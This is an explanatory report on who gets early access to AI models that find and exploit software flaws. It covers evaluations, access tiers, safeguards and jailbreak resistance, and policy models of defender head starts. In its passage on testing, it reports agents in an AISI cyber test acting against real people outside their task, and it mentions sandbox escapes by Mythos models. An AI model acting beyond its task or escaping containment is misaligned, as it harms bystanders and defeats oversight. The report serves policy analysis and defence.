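# Who gets early access to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws: government and industry arrangements

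## What can these models do, and what does access mean?

Cyber-capable models are AI models that find or exploit software flaws so well that their developers, or a government, limit who may use them. The first to draw wide attention was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept it from the general public and gave it to about 50 organisations for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Its competitor OpenAI has since built models that it rates "Critical", the top level of its scale of cyber risk. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release, and in the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for early access to models above a classified capability threshold. Most of these arrangements follow a policy called differential access, which means giving defenders stronger AI tools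 than other users get, or giving them sooner.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow. Most begin as ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing input check, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the oldest flaw Mythos Preview had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that turns a flaw into a working attack. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and that has no patch.

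Billions of devices encrypt their connections with wolfSSL, an open-source library (its code is public and free to reuse). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. A criminal with a forged certificate could run a copy of a bank's website that looked entirely legitimate to customers.

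A model's finding needs checking before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms reproduces the fault, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the code. About one in ten of the serious findings assessed by late May was false, and maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-written bug reports from other sources.

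The finder then sends the report privately to the software's maintainers. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for a set time so that a fix can reach users first. During that time, the maintainers write a patch, the change that removes the flaw. Patches for the more serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic follows the industry's convention and publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Each disclosed flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, the CVE list. The wolfSSL flaw, listed as CVE-2026-5194, now has a patch, but an affected router or payment terminal stays vulnerable until someone installs it.

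An attacker can exploit the flaw at any of these stages. During the private period, anyone who finds the same flaw independently, or steals the report, has a zero-day. Once the patch is published, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. Every machine without the update is then a target, and neglected devices can stay exposed for years. Partly patched systems are also at risk. Researchers at the think tank RAND watched one AI model build on the progress a different model had made against a target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) may break into partly patched systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

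Many intrusions don't require a new flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but found nothing novel in the weaknesses the attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Limits on the strongest models therefore address only part of the problem.

### One skill, two uses

To show that a flaw is real, a defender reads the code, guesses where its assumptions fail, and feeds it input that breaks them, much as an attacker would. A working exploit is the best proof a maintainer can receive, but attackers can also use it against anyone who has not installed a patch.

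Developers cannot easily remove the ability to find and exploit software flaws from a model that is good at programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. OpenAI, however, trained one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, directly to identify vulnerabilities. The same ability is useful for routine security maintenance. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to test a staging copy of its own research platform, and fixed a previously unknown misconfiguration that could have let an intruder impersonate other users.

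Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that runs an unrestricted agent on its own network could bring the network down, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target.

### What changed in 2026

AISI mainly tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks of computers and services in which a model starts with a foothold and must complete an attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,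 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

It failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI then received a newer version of the model, the one Project Glasswing's members had. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The difference between the versions explains a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that some of the sceptics had relied on tests of the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5.

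Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. They were small networks without active defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a suite of narrower exercises, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The suite is now nearly too easy to measure such models, since only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

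Another test, ExploitBench, measures how well models can build a working exploit from a known vulnerability, the skill that matters most once a patch is public. In results that Anthropic published in May, all the models could trigger the flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any progress towards controlling the program, and Mythos Preview scored highest. By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. SecurityWeek reports that Astra also found two zero-days on its own in a separate evaluation.

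### The strongest models of late 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

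Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched their safeguards off, nobody acted as a security team, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The results therefore reduce, but do not remove, the doubt that AISI expressed in April about well-defended systems. Despite the remaining doubt, the NCSC, which had reviewed the range's design, published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

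Results are more modest in tests on real products. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find zero-days in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

It is less clear how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's, because AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other developers' models later. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor, Mythos 5, across the company's internal cyber tests, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, covered a further gain in November. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can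 download and run, are some months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with weights public since November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June.

### What "access" can mean

Most people with access to a strong model use it with safeguards: refusal training, classifiers that screen requests, and monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two versions of one underlying model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that when Fable 5, the public version, came out in June, its classifiers passed suspect cyber requests to a weaker model. Users get nearly all of the model's general ability but little of its security skill, which annoys honest defenders whose work looks like an attack. The risk is that someone persuades the model to comply anyway.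 OpenAI says that in its tests GPT-6 Astra declines 91.5% of such "jailbreak" attempts on cyber topics, or all but about one in twelve, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Vetted users can get the model with fewer safeguards through an access programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security professionals, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that want Mythos for security work to the same programme. These users can search for flaws and build exploits to prove the flaws are real, but so can a dishonest employee or someone who steals an employee's password. The developer keeps some control because the model runs on computers where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. A government can also force the developer to act. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big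 gains in coding and robotics*, reports that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

Testing before release is a narrower kind of access. An evaluator such as AISI gets an unreleased model for a short time, often with safeguards off, to learn what it can do. AISI, for example, had a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. This lets a government warn others early, but testing alone doesn't fix any software. Testing also carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access and a few of them acted against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its evaluations.

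Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can use it without further permission from the developer. They can run it privately, even on secret material, and can adapt it or remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights could use the model just as freely.

The most limited form of access is to receive only the model's findings. A maintainer who gets a report from Anthropic can fix the flaw without using the model. A scanning service is close to this. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes one that Anthropic opened to companies' security teams in August and that requires human review. The recipient cannot direct the search freely or use the model on someone else's system. The danger is that someone could steal the findings, which are valuable to attackers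 while the flaws remain unpatched.

### Who is involved

- Developers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, train the models and run the access programmes.
- Software makers such as Microsoft and Mozilla find and patch flaws in their own products.
- Volunteer maintainers look after much of the open-source code inside those products, often in their spare time.
- Infrastructure operators, such as banks and power companies, run other people's software and have to install the patches.
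- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence for the United States and also protects its most sensitive networks, so it has uses for vulnerabilities on both sides.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US civilian agencies and infrastructure operators.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the US president and coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
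- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models, sometimes jointly with its British counterpart.
- AISI is that counterpart, and it works closely with the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency.

### Timeline, February to November 2026

- February: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
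- May: AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed both of its cyber ranges.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders.
- Later in June: Anthropic suspended both models under a US government directive.
- 23 July: CAISI and AISI published a joint test of a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
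- August: AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people.
- September: OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability.
- 6 October: Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers.
- November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra later in the month.

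## Why give defenders access first?

The case for giving defenders access first is that their job takes longer. Attackers and defenders use cyber-capable models for much the same work, but an attacker needs only a working exploit, whereas a defender's patch protects nobody until users install it. If both get a new model on the same day, the attacker tends to finish first, even though the release might look even-handed.

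Anthropic gave a version of this reason in April, when it wanted defenders to have more time to harden their systems, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, say they coined the policy's name, "differential access," about a year earlier in their 2025 report, *Asymmetry by Design*. They meant the difference in capability between attackers and defenders. Keeping a model from attackers can widen that difference, and so can helping defenders use the model.

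### How a head start could work

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the argument as a game. A developer decides whether to release a new AI model to both sides at once, to the defender some weeks early, or to nobody. The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws in weekly rounds, and each step has a fixed chance of success per round.

Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated those chances from benchmark results. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, and the attacker then has a 26% chance each week of building an exploit. The defender has a 31% chance each week of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it. These figures imply that, on average, an attacker has a working exploit after about seven weeks, while a defender ships a patch after about ten and needs nine more weeks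 to get it onto every machine. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs almost 12 weeks to get a working exploit, so a defender with Mythos Preview ships the patch first on average.

When both sides received each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, and the defender was hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone cut the frequency to 0.26. The best head start was 24 weeks when the game had two flaws and 12 weeks when it had one.

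Those durations depend on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues had to assume, so they are a poor guide to how long a real programme should last. The preference for some head start is more robust, holding in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the pair of models, when the researchers varied the estimated chances. But the game assumes that the defender's route is longer. It also assumes that the attacker uses the older model until the developer releases the new one, which rules out a theft or a rival's release cutting the head start short.

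Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start on individual flaws, but AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during that time. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication" among reports from people who use the same tools. Landolt and colleagues argue that early access to AI models can restore some of the protection that private reporting is losing.

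### What has to go right

Giving defenders access first works only if attackers lack an equally capable tool during the head start, defenders use that time to fix flaws, and the fixes reach users before attackers catch up.

**Attackers lack an equal tool.** Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the public models of its time. It scored 57.2 on one cyber test, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing. The public versions of those two models also restricted high-risk cyber work. Even the policy's supporters expect such gaps to close. Restricting release "only buys time", according to an article in Just Security. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls that time an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able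 to do and can prepare for it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that what matters is how soon each group can obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Public test scores give little information about who can get access to which models. A state agency can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one, while a volunteer maintainer often has none of these options. Restriction may therefore delay ordinary defenders longer than capable attackers.

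**Defenders use the time.** Commey also calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the head start ends. If the defender needs two years on average and the attacker three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the defender needs about five months and the attacker just over a year, and the chance rises to about 70%. Nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take.

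A model that is good at finding flaws may be less good at repairing them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models on attack and repair in five private software environments, where the models could not have seen the answers in training. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. People have to do much of the remaining work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that defenders must fit a model into their own systems and routines, and that many critical organisations lack the expertise. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly argues that the value of trusted access depends on rapid prioritisation and effective repair.

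**Fixes reach users in time.** Faster patch writing may achieve little if users install patches as slowly as before. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* summarises 2022 modelling by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the model, if software could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without such software. If users installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25%.

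### The three approaches of *Asymmetry by Design*

The 2025 report proposes a way for developers to decide how much to restrict access to a model. Developers first rate the model's cyber skills on a seven-level scale, based on AISI's, that runs from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. The highest rating in any area becomes the overall rating, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5.

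The report then rates possible users on maturity, which means good security and the capacity to adopt AI tools, and criticality, which means how much others depend on the organisation. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft rate high on both, and the report calls them keystone defenders. Many power and water companies are critical but not mature. Independent security researchers are often mature, and although few others depend on them directly, they can find flaws in widely used software.

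| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Modest, such as those of widely available open-weight models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Basic login, light monitoring |
| Manage Access | Medium or higher risk | Vetted users in tiers, with the fewest safeguards for the most mature and critical | Identity checks, filters on exploit requests, detailed logs |
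| Deny by Default | State-level, or able to defeat ordinary defences | A select few; others may receive findings or security tests | Background checks, secure terminals, constant monitoring |

The more capable a model is, the more mature its users generally need to be, though better controls can relax this requirement. For instance, a developer could train a smaller model that is useful only for a particular security task, so that anyone who stole it would gain less. Filters can block exploit-writing for the general public while allowing it for verified researchers. Monitoring is harder to arrange because the logs that would reveal misuse may also contain a defender's network details and customer data. Encryption can reduce this conflict between monitoring and confidentiality, but competition may make it worse, since customers may prefer the developer that monitors them least.

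Even under Deny by Default, the report recommends that some defenders benefit from the model. Otherwise an "offensive overhang" could develop, in which rival states build or steal similar models while defenders have no experience of them. For example, the report suggests that the model's owner could run simulated state-level attacks on important companies and tell them what it found, without letting them use the model.

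Project Glasswing closely resembles another of the report's proposals, a small coalition of keystone defenders who search their own code for flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the kinds of partner they had in mind joined it, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

The framework's weak point is that it uses capability as a stand-in for risk. Commey observes that two equally capable models can need different policies if attackers have a substitute for only one of them. The 2025 report partly accounts for this by suggesting that developers may prefer to promote access where open-weight models already match a new model. But it leaves most of the detailed analysis of likely threats to others, and without that analysis any particular threshold is hard to justify.

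### A simple timing model

A short formula shows how the conditions interact:

Flaws still exposed when attackers catch up = r × max(0, F − pL)

F is the number of flaws defenders find, p is the number they patch each month, L is the lead in months, and r is the chance that attackers find the same flaw. The "max" stops the number of unpatched flaws from falling below zero. The numbers below are illustrative.

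| Case | F | p | L | r | Flaws exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Twice as many flaws found | 2,000 | 100 | 6 | 0.3 | 420 |
| Half the lead | 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 0.3 | 210 |
| Patching 50% faster | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Attackers twice as likely to find each flaw | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 0.6 | 240 |

In the starting case, defenders patch 600 of 1,000 flaws in six months, and attackers find 30% of the remaining 400, or 120. Patching 10% faster reduces exposure exactly as much as having 10% more time. If the number of flaws found doubles, defenders must patch about 267 a month to keep exposure at 120.

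The six-month lead prevents 180 exposures in both cases. Without it, the formula gives 300 exposed flaws instead of 120 in the starting case, and 600 instead of 420 when F doubles. The rise from 120 to 420 does not show that searching is harmful, because the extra 1,000 flaws were already in the software and attackers could have found them even if defenders had not looked. But more searching does not increase the lead's benefit unless patching also speeds up, and it leaves a longer list of unpatched flaws that someone could steal.

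The value of r is largely guesswork. The nearest thing to evidence comes from maintainers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. That estimate covers only people who report the bugs they find, whereas attackers keep theirs secret and may search different code.

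The formula also counts a flaw as harmless once a patch exists. But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and they don't need the newest model to take advantage of it. If users take two months to install updates, then in the starting case the 200 flaws patched in the last two months are still open on some machines, and the true figure could be as high as 320. In Landolt and colleagues' game with two flaws, up to 54% of exploits came from patches, and the share was highest when installation was slow.

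Some patches also fail. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, models wrote patches that stopped the original exploit, but another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks.

Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Defenders can patch the most dangerous flaws first, and attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws available to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security company VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Attackers also catch up at different times, and a state may do so months before an ordinary criminal.

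### Verified users, everyone, or no one

In April, OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools once it had verified them, far more than Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, who objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still limited its most permissive model to selected vendors, organisations and researchers at first, so the two companies disagreed more about how many defenders to include than about giving defenders access first.

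The timing formula partly captures the advantages of wider access. More defenders can patch more code each month, although more accounts also give thieves more chances to shorten the defenders' lead. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot easily reproduce results from a small closed group whose membership depends on one company's private decisions. Wider access allows more independent checking. It doesn't by itself clear the backlog of unpatched flaws, and may lengthen it if the same few maintainers have to handle every report.

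Releasing a model to everyone with safeguards avoids most decisions about who gets access, but the safeguards can block defenders in an emergency. Commey describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in disclosed in July. Commercial models refused to examine the attacker's commands and exploit code, so the team finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, which processed more than 17,000 recorded events. This was a single incident with no controlled comparison.

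Open-weight release goes further, since skilled users can strip the safeguards out. Commey argues that removable safeguards still deter casual misuse, and compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations.
- A head start for defenders, followed by open weights with safeguards, was best in 31.3%.
- Permanently controlled access was best in 18.3%.
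- Open weights with minimal restrictions were best in 6.8%.

These shares are not probabilities, and they shift considerably when Commey widens or narrows the range of assumptions. The head start in this comparison also differs somewhat from the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have not followed early access by releasing their strongest models' weights. The results do show that the case for staged release depends on facts about attackers and defenders that cannot be worked out from theory. Control does best when casual misuse would be severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes, while open release does better when many independent defenders would use the model well.

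Some critics doubt that controlling the strongest models can help much. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the approach "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, and argues for spreading defences across society instead. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects companies' monitoring to matter less as people run powerful models on their own machines. Ee and Kraprayoon accept much of this. They defend restriction as a way to gain time to build those wider defences, but acknowledge that it delays useful products and makes developers' claims harder to check.

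Withholding the model from everyone prevents misuse by customers but gives defenders nothing. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, it leaves attackers and defenders both with the previous model, with no gap between them. Withholding looks worse if a rival has a similar model, because then only the defenders go without. It makes most sense for a short time, while a developer tests its safeguards, or when the developer can search important software itself and send the findings to maintainers.

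### Organisations too small to qualify

Hospitals, water utilities and local authorities often need help most, but a policy that favours mature organisations gives them access last. Ee and Kraprayoon call these underserved groups "trailing-edge organizations". Many got by with weak security because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so that protection may disappear. Before Mythos Preview existed, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warned of a dramatic rise in attacks on such organisations. *Asymmetry by Design* itself acknowledges that restricted access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

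Supporters of the policy reply that a small hospital gains little from a model it has no staff to run. The hospital doesn't write its operating system or the software in its scanners, and it can't patch either itself. If Microsoft or a medical equipment maker finds the flaw first, it can provide the fix to every customer. A security company with hundreds of clients can also spread the benefit, so giving it access may protect more hospitals than giving access to any single hospital would.

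The reply is convincing for flaws in widely used products if customers install the fixes. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that patching everything is often unnecessary, and that it disrupts hospitals and utilities, which run around the clock. These organisations need advice on which flaws matter and what else they can do when they cannot patch.

The argument for giving defenders access first is much less convincing for mistakes in an organisation's own set-up. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and describes misconfiguration as the main problem in all five. Before the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, remote access to the network did not require a second proof of identity, a weakness that no software maker could have fixed with a patch.

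Somebody has to examine each organisation's systems, and giving large technology companies early access doesn't fund that work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want the US government to develop cheaper automated security testing, first for its own networks and then for others. Ee and Kraprayoon propose public funding for engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations. They cite UPGRADE, an American health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools in.

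## How do AI companies choose who may use their strongest cyber models?

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different rules. Anthropic picked a few dozen organisations whose software much of the world depends on, whereas OpenAI asked defenders of any size to prove who they were. Each has since adopted much of the other's approach, and both now run tiered access programmes. Applicants who pass a fairly quick check can use models for defensive work, while those who pass a longer review can use models that will also build exploits and attack systems for authorised tests.

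### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing started in April with eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview, and could use it on open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, including $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and the other $1.5 million to the Apache Software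 Foundation.

When Anthropic named its partners in April, it didn't publish its criteria for choosing them. It did so in June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The expansion added more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. RTTNews lists Samsung, Okta, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the new members.

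This test ranks organisations by how much others depend on them, which *Asymmetry by Design* calls criticality. It favours suppliers, because a company that writes software for thousands of hospitals might put 100 million people at risk, but hardly any single hospital could.

Anthropic considered 200 members too few. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It said it kept the group small because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

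Defenders outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic also started in April. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and the programme relaxed those blocks for approved accounts. At first it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, not Mythos. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists the work the account could now do. The list includes basic penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), red teaming (imitating a real attacker, often over a longer period) and bug bounty work (looking for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report).

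In August Anthropic added another way to get access to Mythos 5 when it began working with security companies to build the model into products that give users only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this makes the risk much lower, because the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly.

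On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest. Its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids or flight systems |
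| Individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same models: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later releases. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards block. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), extortion and election interference.

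Anthropic compared its access levels on 50 tasks from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, using Opus 5.5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 tasks at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. They stopped 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, under which the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Defense Access therefore changes little on tasks like these. Red Team Access removes the technical barrier, so preventing misuse depends on vetting and monitoring.

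The October change also altered how Anthropic selects participants. Anthropic chose Glasswing members by the importance of their code, but a new applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let it do. Running a power grid is not enough by itself to qualify, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access instead.

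### OpenAI: from identity checks to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone preparing a patch or an attack. Because the purpose isn't clear from the wording alone, OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The rules still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

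A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI added more tiers and offered a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to users in the highest ones. This version of GPT-5.4 refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, which is useful for studying malware. OpenAI also gave it to CAISI and AISI for testing, but Axios reported that other US government agencies could not yet use it.

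An example that OpenAI published in May shows how the tiers differ. A user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, while the same model with trusted access writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live targets and shows that it works by breaking into the test server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable.

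Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by reorganising trusted access into two tiers under Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

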